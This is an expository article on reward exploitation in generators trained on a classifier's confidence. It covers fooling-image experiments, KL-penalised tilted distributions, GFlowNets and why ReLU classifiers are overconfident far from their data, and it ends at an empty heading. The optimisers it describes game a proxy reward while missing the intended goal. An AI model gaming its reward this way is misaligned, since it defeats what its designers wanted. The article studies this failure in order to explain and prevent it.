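# How a generator exploits an overconfident classifier used as its reward

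## A generator rewarded by a classifier: the parts and the terms

A classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into categories, and a generator is a model that produces new samples, such as images, molecules or text. Developers can train a generator by using a classifier's score for a category as its reward. A known weakness of this method is that training can push the score almost to its maximum while the samples become things no person would put in that category.

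In the simplest case, a developer has a classifier that recognises handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and wants a generator that produces 3s. The generator starts from random weights and is given no examples of handwriting. Its only feedback on each image is the probability the classifier assigns to "3", and training adjusts the generator's weights to raise that probability. The probability rises to nearly 1, but the images are speckles of grey and white pixels in which nobody would find a 3. Researchers have made such images for classifiers of photographs as well as digits.

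### Scores, images and goals

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_c$, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to a class, here the class that the generator is supposed to produce. If the logit for "3" is 12 and the other nine logits are all 2, the confidence in "3" is about 0.9996. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the confidence unchanged, because only the differences between logits affect it. A confidence of 0.9996 therefore means that the logit for "3" is much larger than the other nine. An image can produce such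 logits without looking much like a 3, and the classifier has no eleventh class for images that are not digits.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains images of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 grey levels for each of the 784 pixels, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images, and nearly all of them look like static. Images that a pen could have made fill a tiny, structured part of this space. A 3 stays in that part if it is slanted or its stroke is thickened, but not if its pixels are shuffled. The small part of input space where real data lie is called the data manifold, and an input outside it is "off the data". A prior is a generative model of the real data, usually a pretrained generator, that assigns each sample a higher probability the more plausible it is as data.

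The intended goal is what the designers want from the samples, which here is that people recognise them as 3s. The proxy reward is the score used in training, which here is the classifier's confidence or its logarithm. The proxy is attractive because it nearly always agrees with the goal on photographs of real handwriting. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law has several variants, which differ in why the measure fails.

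### Why anyone rewards a generator with a classifier

A classifier can replace human judges when training needs more judgements than people can easily provide, which may be hundreds of thousands. It makes each one in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost and always by the same standard. Often the classifier already exists. It also has a test score that looks like a guarantee of reliability, although the test images come from the same source as the training images and include no static.

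A classifier can even replace a training dataset. *Conditioning GAN Without Training Dataset* (2024) starts from a pretrained generator that produces random faces and a pretrained face classifier, and keeps both fixed. A third, small network learns which inputs to feed the generator so that the classifier returns the requested class. The only training signal is the mismatch between the requested class and the classifier's output. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, also replaces a dataset with a reward, but on a larger scale. In ordinary fine-tuning, developers supply new examples and keep the old loss function. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning instead makes the reward function the objective.

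Bayes' rule shows what goes missing in the exchange. The distribution that the developer wants is that of real images of the class, and it has two factors:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The classifier estimates the first factor, how likely the class is given the image. The second factor, $p(x)$, is how likely the image is regardless of class, and it rules out static because static has a low $p(x)$. *Generator Born from Classifier* (Yu and Wang, 2023) attributes the gap between predictive and generative models mainly to the missing $p(x)$.

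Two attempts to get images out of an ordinary digit classifier show how much the results depend on the second factor, $p(x)$. *Use Classifier as Generator* (Li, 2022), a student project, took an MNIST classifier with 96% test accuracy and adjusted the pixels of a blank image to raise the score for a chosen digit. Since $p(x)$ was unknown, Li substituted a crude guess that penalised distance from the average training image. The results were blurry but recognisable. Li also found that a more accurate classifier did not always give better images, and that classifiers trained for too many rounds gave noisy ones. This small experiment is evidence against using test accuracy to measure a classifier's fitness as a reward.

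Yu and Wang trained a whole generator from a fixed classifier, without any images, and it produced legible digits. One term in their loss function makes the gap between the scores of the requested class and the runner-up match a particular small value, so a score can be too high as well as too low. A second term requires that training the classifier on the generated samples would leave its weights unchanged, as training on the real data roughly would. In effect, the method recovers some information about $p(x)$ from the weights. The networks were small and the classifier had only 500 training digits, so the result is stronger evidence that the class score is insufficient than that a generator can be trained without data.

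### Three things training can aim for

"Train the generator on the reward" can mean three different things, and they have different solutions. The plainest is to maximise the expected reward. Write $p$ for the generator's distribution over samples and $r(x)$ for the reward:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\,r(x)\,]$$

The best possible generator under this target puts all its probability on the highest-scoring inputs, because the target doesn't reward variety or resemblance to data. If one strange image scores 0.9999 and every genuine 3 scores 0.9998, the best generator produces the strange image every time.

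Reward-proportional sampling replaces the maximum with a whole distribution. The reward $R(x)$ must now be zero or positive, and training fits a sampler to

$$p(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x)$$

so that an object with twice the reward turns up twice as often. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are the main family of models built for this. A GFlowNet constructs an object step by step, for instance a molecule fragment by fragment, and learns a probability for each step such that it finishes at object $x$ with probability proportional to $R(x)$, as Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) set out in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*. Its usual training signal is a reward function, where most generative models learn from examples, a contrast that *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) draws.

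GFlowNets use the same ingredients as reinforcement learning, but *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) describes a different outcome, a policy that samples from the target distribution instead of one that maximises reward. This holds for a perfectly trained sampler, but in practice a GFlowNet can get stuck sampling one group of high-reward objects. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) explain that exploration matters so much because training can only correct the probabilities in regions the sampler visits.

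Sampling in proportion to reward stops the generator from producing only a single image, but it does not make the samples resemble the data. Let $R(x)$ be the confidence in "3", and suppose a fairly good classifier gives static a confidence of only 0.001. Static images outnumber recognisable digits by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so static still accounts for nearly all of the total $Z$, and a perfect sampler would produce almost nothing else. The average reward would be low, so the developer would notice. But if the classifier is confident about a fair share of the static, the average reward is high even though the samples are almost all static.

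Bringing in a prior addresses this directly. The third target is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, a cost on how far the generator's distribution moves from the prior:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\,r(x)\,] - a\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is the average of $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows large when $p$ often produces things that $q$ almost never would. The number $a$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the solution, the tilted distribution:

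$$p^*(x) = \frac{\text{prior}(x)\, e^{r(x)/a}}{Z}$$

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the proof for $a = 1$. Expanding the KL term and collecting everything under one average turns the objective into $a \log Z - a\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on the generator. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $p = p^*$, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum. The solution approaches the prior as $a$ grows, and concentrates on the highest-scoring samples that the prior allows as $a$ shrinks towards zero. If the prior treats all images alike, the formula becomes reward-proportional sampling with $R(x) = e^{r(x)/a}$.

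The developer's choice of $r$ matters a good deal. With $r(x) = \log p(c \mid x)$ and $a = 1$, the tilted distribution is $\text{prior}(x)\,p(c \mid x)/Z$, which is Bayes' rule again with the prior in place of $p(x)$. If $r$ is the plain confidence $p(c \mid x)$ and $a$ is still 1, the tilt raises the probability of the best possible image relative to the worst by at most a factor of $e$, about 2.7, so the images hardly reflect the class.

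The priors in most of this work are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps until an image remains. It learns these steps from real images that developers have added noise to. Because it too builds its output step by step, developers can train it further on a reward, using reinforcement learning or GFlowNet methods.

*Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compares the first and third targets with classifiers as the reward. Each run started from a copy of a pretrained diffusion model and used either MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the version without a KL penalty reached an average log-confidence of -0.00027, which corresponds to a confidence above 0.999. But its images were much further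 from real images of the class than those from the paper's own method of sampling from the tilted distribution. Their Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of that gap, was 1.77, against 0.47 for the paper's method. When the reward was for even digits of any kind, the generator without the penalty came to produce only a single digit. Its samples were near-copies of one another rather than static, perhaps because the generator started from a model that could already produce digits and photographs. This failure is milder than the one in the opening example, but a developer who watched only the reward would have missed it too.

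In the same paper, Venkatraman and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed parts of the target in a toy problem with 25 clusters of points. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, traced this failure to a reward function that did not match the stated target, and recovered the full distribution after correcting it. They also proved that the GFlowNet-derived loss equals, up to a constant factor, the loss of Trust-PCL, an older reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty. The target determines what a perfectly trained generator would produce, whether the algorithm comes from GFlowNet or reinforcement learning research.

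The penalty has a similar effect outside image classification. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates crystals and is rewarded for a chosen property, such as density. Without the penalty, the model could drift so far from its pretrained state that it no longer produced chemically reasonable structures. A heavy penalty kept the compositions diverse but slowed progress towards the chosen property.

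### What the failure needs

A generator can exploit an overconfident classifier only if the classifier gives high scores to some inputs unlike its training data and the generator's training can reach those inputs.

If the classifier gave low confidence to everything that is not a digit, maximising its score could still reduce the variety of the generator's images, but it could not lead the generator to produce static. If high-scoring static exists but the generator cannot produce it, the classifier's weakness does no harm. The fixed generator of faces in *Conditioning GAN Without Training Dataset* is close to this second case, since the small network in front of it can only choose among images that the generator already makes. How far training can reach depends on the generator's starting point, the penalty, the length of training and the search method. Random guessing might never find a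 rare high-scoring pattern among $10^{1888}$ images, whereas a method that follows the classifier's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, can move directly towards one.

The same two conditions also occur without a classifier. Venkatraman and colleagues describe them in simulated robots that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. The score in this case is a learned estimate of how well each action will turn out. Simply maximising it can pick actions that are rare in the record, where the estimate is least reliable.

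## What the experiments show: confident scores for unrecognisable images

A fooling image is unrecognisable to people, but a classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) had hoped to generate recognisable pictures but produced thousands of fooling images. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, their paper on the results, made the problem widely known.

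### Three ways of searching for a high score

The experiments used two classifiers with fixed weights. LeNet was trained on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST and misclassified 0.94% of test digits. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, a respectable result at the time. Both networks are more than a decade old, so the percentages below describe early classifiers.

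The main search method was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by random change and selection. The algorithm stored the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step it picked one stored image at random, altered it and passed the result to the classifier. If the altered image scored higher than the stored image for any class, it replaced that image. The algorithm used only the classifier's confidence scores, without photographs, handwriting or gradients.

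Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. These networks combine functions such as sines and bell curves, so their images tend to have symmetry and repetition. The indirect encoding can produce recognisable images. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used it to breed such pictures by selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label often fitted the name the breeder had chosen.

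The third method was gradient ascent on AlexNet. It started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and changed the pixels in whichever direction raised AlexNet's confidence, until that confidence reached 99.99%.

| Search method | Digit classifier (LeNet) | Photograph classifier (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution on raw pixels | median confidence 99.99% after 200 generations | median 21.59% after 20,000 generations; at least 99% in 45 classes |
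| Evolution on pattern-producing networks | median 99.99% after 200 generations | median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
| Gradient ascent on pixels | not reported | 99.99% for the 20 classes shown |

Within 50 generations, every run on raw pixels had found unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, for all ten digits. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the small training set was to blame, so they tested a network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Evolution on raw pixels did much worse there, mainly because mutating pixels at random was a poor way to find the high-scoring images that existed. The pattern-producing networks reached four times the median confidence in a quarter of the generations, and gradient ascent reached near-certainty by changing raw pixels.

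The evolved images' median confidence of 88.11% is about as high as the median for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The paper's appendix, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, reports a median of 86.7% for those photographs and 60.3% for all 50,000 validation photographs. A developer who looked only at the scores could not have told the evolved images from correctly classified photographs.

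Many of the evolved images contain recognisable features of the class they were assigned. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Images that LeNet classified as a 1 tend to contain vertical bars. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the confidence slightly, so the repetition was raising the score. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that evolution only had to produce features that set a class apart from the others, and that the classifiers relied little on how the parts of an object fit together. Some of the images make sense once the viewer knows the label, so "unrecognisable" here means that a person would not guess the label without being told. That judgement rests on inspection, but the paper prints enough images for readers to check it.

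Dogs and cats were harder to fake than other classes. ImageNet has many breeds of each, and Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The classifier may have overfitted less on these animals because it had more training images of them. Alternatively, the softmax may be responsible, since an image can get a high confidence for one breed of spaniel only if it scores well above every similar breed. If the second explanation is right, a reward based on confidence would be easier to exploit for classes that aren't similar to any others.

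When Nguyen and colleagues added a term to gradient ascent that pulled the image back towards the average photograph, the results became more recognisable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, though some of the images were clearer. The differences in score are tiny, but training a generator only to maximise confidence would still favour the less recognisable image.

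### A second network, and retraining

A fooling image might work only because of one network's random starting weights. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one network and tested them on another with the same design and training data but different starting weights. The second network gave the same top label as the first to an average of 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the MNIST images. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images.

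Transfer was weaker between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a newer network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match about 0.1% of the time. The networks must therefore share part of the weakness, presumably because they learned from the same photographs. The rest is specific to each network, since when both agreed on a label, the network an image was evolved for nearly always gave the higher confidence.

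Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against the average confidence of three networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so these images fooled all three.

Training a classifier to recognise fooling images did not stop evolution from producing new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class for fooling images to the MNIST training set, filled it with 6,000 evolved images and trained a new network. They then evolved images to fool that network, added them to the eleventh class and trained another. After fifteen networks, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the median confidence for newly evolved images was still 99.15%. The median was lowest for the fourth network, at 72.52%, and rose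 to 97.55% for the fifth. The error on ordinary digits stayed between 0.83% and 1.01% throughout, so test accuracy did not indicate how easily a network could be fooled.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 fooling images into a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. Retraining did not prevent fooling without this overrepresentation. The researchers suspected that the fooling images were easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

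A further check supports this explanation. The retrained network put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the new class, although people could recognise what those images showed. It had learned to detect the style of the pattern-producing networks, and the images evolved to test it had the same style. The drop to 11.7% is therefore good evidence that the network resists images of that kind, but weak evidence about other kinds.

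### High confidence without a search

All these images came from a search for high scores, so they could be rare cases that a classifier would never otherwise be given. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, tested a digit classifier on images that nobody had optimised. They took handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 alphabets, shrank them to the size of MNIST digits and removed those that a person might read as a digit. The remaining 31,460 characters made up 76% of the test set, and MNIST digits the other 24%.

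No confidence threshold separated the Omniglot characters from the MNIST digits. Of the 5,644 images that received a confidence of effectively 1, the highest value the computer's arithmetic could represent, 343 were Omniglot characters. A reliable classifier would have given these characters low confidence. On MNIST alone, a threshold that kept about 90% of the digits had excluded every misclassified one.

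The 343 characters that reached maximum confidence are about 1% of the Omniglot images, whereas roughly half of the real digits reached it. Confidence therefore helps distinguish digits from other images, and a 1% rate may be tolerable in a system that only sorts incoming images. The same rate is much worse in a reward, because a generator trained to maximise confidence can produce such images every time. The test covers only inputs fairly close to the data, since Omniglot characters are also pen strokes on a plain background. The theory of overconfidence explains why confidence can be high even further away.

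### Near cases for a trained generator

No published experiment appears to have trained a generator, such as a GFlowNet or a diffusion sampler, from random weights on a classifier's confidence alone, with no prior, and asked people to judge the results. The evidence comes from similar experiments. Samplers with a classifier reward usually start from a model of the data. For example, *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) uses a digit classifier's log-confidence as the reward, but its sampler starts from a diffusion model already trained on MNIST.

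In *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Akten and Grierson (2016) used an agent that drew step by step, as a GFlowNet would. It used tree search, which explores many possible continuations, to find strokes that raised a classifier's score. With deep networks as the classifier, the agent reached 99.99% confidence with drawings that mostly looked like random noise to people. The drawings were less varied but noticeably recognisable when the classifier was a shallow model, so the drawing procedure could produce better images. However, the agent ran a new search for each picture and did not train a generator.

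In a closely related case, researchers visualise what a classifier has learned by adjusting an image to activate a chosen part of it as strongly as possible. Without a prior over images, the results often have high-frequency patterns and unnatural colours, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) reinterprets the procedure as a form of sampling and attributes the fooling images to the missing prior. This connects the older experiments to samplers, but only as an interpretation, not as a test of a trained sampler.

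Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, trained a generator from scratch against a fixed digit classifier to produce training images for a smaller "student" classifier when the original data are unavailable. The student learns to imitate the fixed classifier's outputs. The generator's loss function has three terms. The first rewards confidence in whichever digit the fixed classifier ranks highest, the second an even spread of samples over the ten digits, and the third strong activity in the classifier's internal features.

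With all three terms, the student classified 98.20% of real test digits correctly. With the confidence term alone, its accuracy was 78.77%, lower than the 88.01% it reached using images from an untrained generator. Chen and colleagues attributed this to an uneven mix of digits. Adding only the term for an even spread raised accuracy to 97.25%, which suggests that training on confidence alone made the samples less useful by reducing their variety.

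But student accuracy doesn't reliably indicate what the images look like. The 88.01% result shows that a student can learn a good deal about digits from noise if another classifier labels it. Chen and colleagues averaged the images from the full method by class, and the averages resembled those of real digits. But averaging removes noise, so an individual image could still be hard to read. The experiment shows that confidence alone can spoil a generator trained from scratch, but not whether the spoiled samples were fooling images.

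### When the samples stay on the data

In two other experiments, generators guided by classifiers did not drift into static, and each result helps to isolate a cause.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, used a classifier to filter a model's own output. They started with a generator trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and a selection process kept 2,500 of them for the next round of training. The selection compared $K$ images at a time and kept image $x_k$ with probability

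$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ was a multiple of a confidence from a classifier with 92.39% test accuracy.

When $r$ depended on the classifier's confidence in "airplane", the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another run, $r$ depended on the classifier's highest confidence, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the proportions of the ten classes kept drifting apart because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Mixing real images into each round kept the proportions roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The reported effect of the confidence reward was a shift in the mix of classes, with no mention of static.

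The mathematics helps to explain the difference. Ferbach and colleagues show that, when $K$ is very large and each new model fits the selected images perfectly, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the initial generator. This is the tilted distribution with $p_0$ as the prior and $a = 1/t$, so each round weakens the hold of the prior. An image to which $p_0$ gives zero probability still has zero probability after any number of rounds. If retraining continues on selected images alone, the distribution converges to the part of $p_0$ with the highest reward. In practice the limit is tighter still, since selection cannot keep a fooling image unless one turns up among the 50,000 samples.

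Fooling images probably exist for this classifier too, since Nguyen and colleagues easily found them for others. If so, the result supports the condition that training must be able to reach them. The evidence is not conclusive, because real models do not fit their training images perfectly and small errors could build up over many rounds. Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plots track class proportions and average reward, which might not show a slow decline in the images.

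Yu and Wang trained a generator without images, starting from random weights, so it had no such protection. Their method produced legible digits, as well as recognisable faces using classifiers that were each trained on just 100 small photographs. It avoided producing fooling images because its loss function used much more than the classifier's confidence.

The extra information comes from a theory about how classifiers learn. If gradient descent trains a classifier for long enough, then under certain conditions its weights settle where they separate the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. The margin of an example is the gap between the logit of its correct class and that of the runner-up. Leaving aside a rescaling of the layers, the final weights $w$ must then satisfy

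$$w = \sum_i \sum_{c \neq y_i} \mu_{ic}\,\big[\nabla_w z_{y_i}(x_i) - \nabla_w z_c(x_i)\big], \qquad \mu_{ic} \ge 0$$

where $x_i$ is a training image and $y_i$ its class. The difference in brackets gives the change in the weights that would most increase the gap between the correct class and class $c$ on that image. The multipliers $\mu_{ic}$ can be above zero only for images with the smallest margin, so the trained weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the training images that were hardest to separate.

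Yu and Wang started from known weights and trained the generator to produce images that satisfy this equation, while a second network learned the multipliers. The equation places one condition on the samples for every weight in the classifier, instead of the single condition that confidence places on each image. A speckled image can easily score as a 3, but a set of them is much less likely to satisfy the equation when the weights come from training on real handwriting. The loss function also requires a small gap between each sample's top two scores, which represents the smallest margin among the training images.

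In a two-dimensional test, Yu and Wang placed 18 points on a circle, divided them into three classes and trained a small classifier on them. The region it assigned to each class stretched well beyond the points. A generator rewarded only for the right class could have produced samples anywhere in those regions, but Yu and Wang's produced samples clustered around the original points.

To control noise, Yu and Wang also penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty acts as a simple handmade prior against the speckle found in many fooling images, so it may account for some of the legibility of their results. The method also requires full access to the classifier's weights and a classifier trained until its loss has converged. A developer who can only query a classifier for its scores can't use the equation to recover information about the data.

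## Why a classifier is confident far from its training data

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For $N$ training examples $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The cross-entropy loss on an example is 0.69 when the classifier's confidence in the correct class is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Averaged over the whole data distribution, the loss is lowest when the classifier returns the true probability of each class given the input. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates this standard result.

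Every term in this loss comes from a training example, so the classifier's output on static does not affect it. If two digit classifiers give the same outputs on the handwritten training examples, they have the same loss, even if one gives static a confidence of 0.1 and the other 0.9999, so training does not favour the cautious one. The output on static is a side effect of the network's design, its starting weights and how it fitted the digits. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2021) attributes high confidence off the data mainly to the network learning to be confident about its training examples without learning anything about other inputs.

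Guo and colleagues point out that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them. It can do this by enlarging the weights of its last layer. With two classes, doubling those weights increases a logit gap of 3 to 6 and raises the confidence from 0.953 to 0.998. The same weights apply to every input, so the logit gaps on static double too.

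### Why softmax cannot answer "none of these"

Even a perfect classifier could be confident about static. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it should return:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

Here $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability of image $x$ among images of class $c$. If an image is a billion times less likely than another under every class, the factor of a billion appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The result therefore carries no information about $p(x)$.

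Suppose that all ten digits are equally common, and that a speckled image has a probability of $10^{-900}$ among 3s and $10^{-905}$ among each of the other digits. Nobody would ever see this image in a collection of handwriting, but the correct value of $p(\text{"3"} \mid x)$ is still $1/(1 + 9 \times 10^{-5})$, or about 0.9999, because 3 is by far the best guess if the image has to be a digit.

Without an eleventh class, softmax comes closest to abstaining when it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, which requires ten equal logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that this seldom happens because the exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is 3 higher, the tenth class gets a probability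 of 0.69.

Low confidence can also reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself. For example, a classifier should divide the probability between 1 and 7 when an image is halfway between them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance of a kind of input, such as a photograph of a shoe shown to a digit classifier. Softmax gives a single set of probabilities for both. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects published statements, going back to 2016, that softmax outputs do not measure epistemic uncertainty. The argument from Bayes' rule does not support a claim that strong, because it allows a network to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and many networks are.

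Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested the effect of an option to abstain. Naming the right class of a CIFAR-10 image earned 1 point, a wrong class lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. One network learned to predict the points for each choice, and another was an ordinary classifier. As the researchers added noise to the images, the first network abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. Guessing at random among the ten classes earns −3.5 points on average, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average of its training data will abstain. The ordinary classifier had no training examples for which abstaining was the right answer.

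### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a network built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs) must become high if the input is extreme enough. Many image classifiers are built this way. A ReLU returns $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$.

A ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit in the network switches between these two states, the whole network is a composition of linear maps, so its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and in each region the logits follow one such formula:

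$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ differ from region to region.

Now take any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves away from the origin along a straight line, a ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that has left one cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can cross only finitely many borders, and it must end in a region that stretches to infinity. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

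$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

The first part grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed. Let $k$ be the class whose logit rises fastest along the ray. All its gaps over the other classes grow without limit, and its confidence is

$$p(k \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-(z_k - z_l)}}$$

so the exponentials vanish and the confidence tends to 1.

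Suppose a classifier has two classes and no constant terms. A logit gap of 2 gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Moving the input twice as far from the origin doubles the gap to 4 and raises the confidence to 0.98. At five times the original distance, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. The higher confidence reflects no additional evidence for the class, because the input has only become larger.

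The theorem requires that no two classes share a vector $v_k$ within a region. If two classes tied for the fastest rise, the gap between them would stay constant and the confidence would level off below 1. Ties can also occur along particular rays when the vectors differ, so the theorem holds for almost every direction but not all. Hein and colleagues consider identical vectors hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that ties in every infinite region are very unlikely, since training does not enforce them.

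A radial basis function network instead computes its scores from the distance between the input and stored examples, and each example's influence fades as that distance grows. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from the ReLU network's linear pieces, since softmax alone does not guarantee it.

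### Within the range of valid pixels

The theorem does not directly explain fooling images. Pixel values lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), so an image cannot be scaled up forever. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, add that scaling is a poor model of how images differ from the training data. Moving outwards is the obvious way to leave the data on a two-dimensional plot, but scaling up a handwritten 3 only makes it brighter, and it is doubtful whether a classifier should treat a brighter 3 as foreign.

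To test how far the scaling had to go, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for their MNIST classifier and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour images, so most of the results were no longer valid images. When the researchers cut off the scaled values at 1 to make the images valid again, each classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. With a factor of 8, for instance, this cutoff leaves about seven in eight values at full brightness. The theorem does not cover these images, because they no longer lie on the ray.

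The results are more mixed for ordinary noise and photographs from outside the training data. The table shows the average confidence in the top class for six classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the fully connected network and the two wide residual networks, and Hein and colleagues trained the LeNet and the two residual networks.

| Training data and network | Own test images | Noise | Foreign images |
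|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | not reported | 91% (Gaussian), 83% (uniform) | 92% typeface characters, 87% grey photographs |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99% | 46% | 82% handwritten letters, 49% grey photographs |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | not reported | 77% | 72% photographs of scenes |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 95% | 83% | 80% house numbers |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual | not reported | 77% | 56% photographs of scenes |
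| CIFAR-100, residual | 75% | 61% | 57% house numbers |

The two MNIST classifiers had average confidences of 91% and 46% on noise. The networks differed in design and were tested on different kinds of noise. Hein and colleagues used random pixels and shuffled training images, which they then blurred. The comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the noise, but a developer who knows only that a classifier has learned MNIST digits cannot predict its confidence on noise.

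Confidence on foreign inputs is high in absolute terms, but usually lower than on real data. The standard measure of this difference is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one. A value of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For the fully connected MNIST network and Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 90%, even though average confidence on the noise was 91%. Pearce and colleagues cite values from 75% to 99% across datasets and networks, and note that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this simple confidence score as a hard baseline to beat.

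### Why unfamiliar images often score lower

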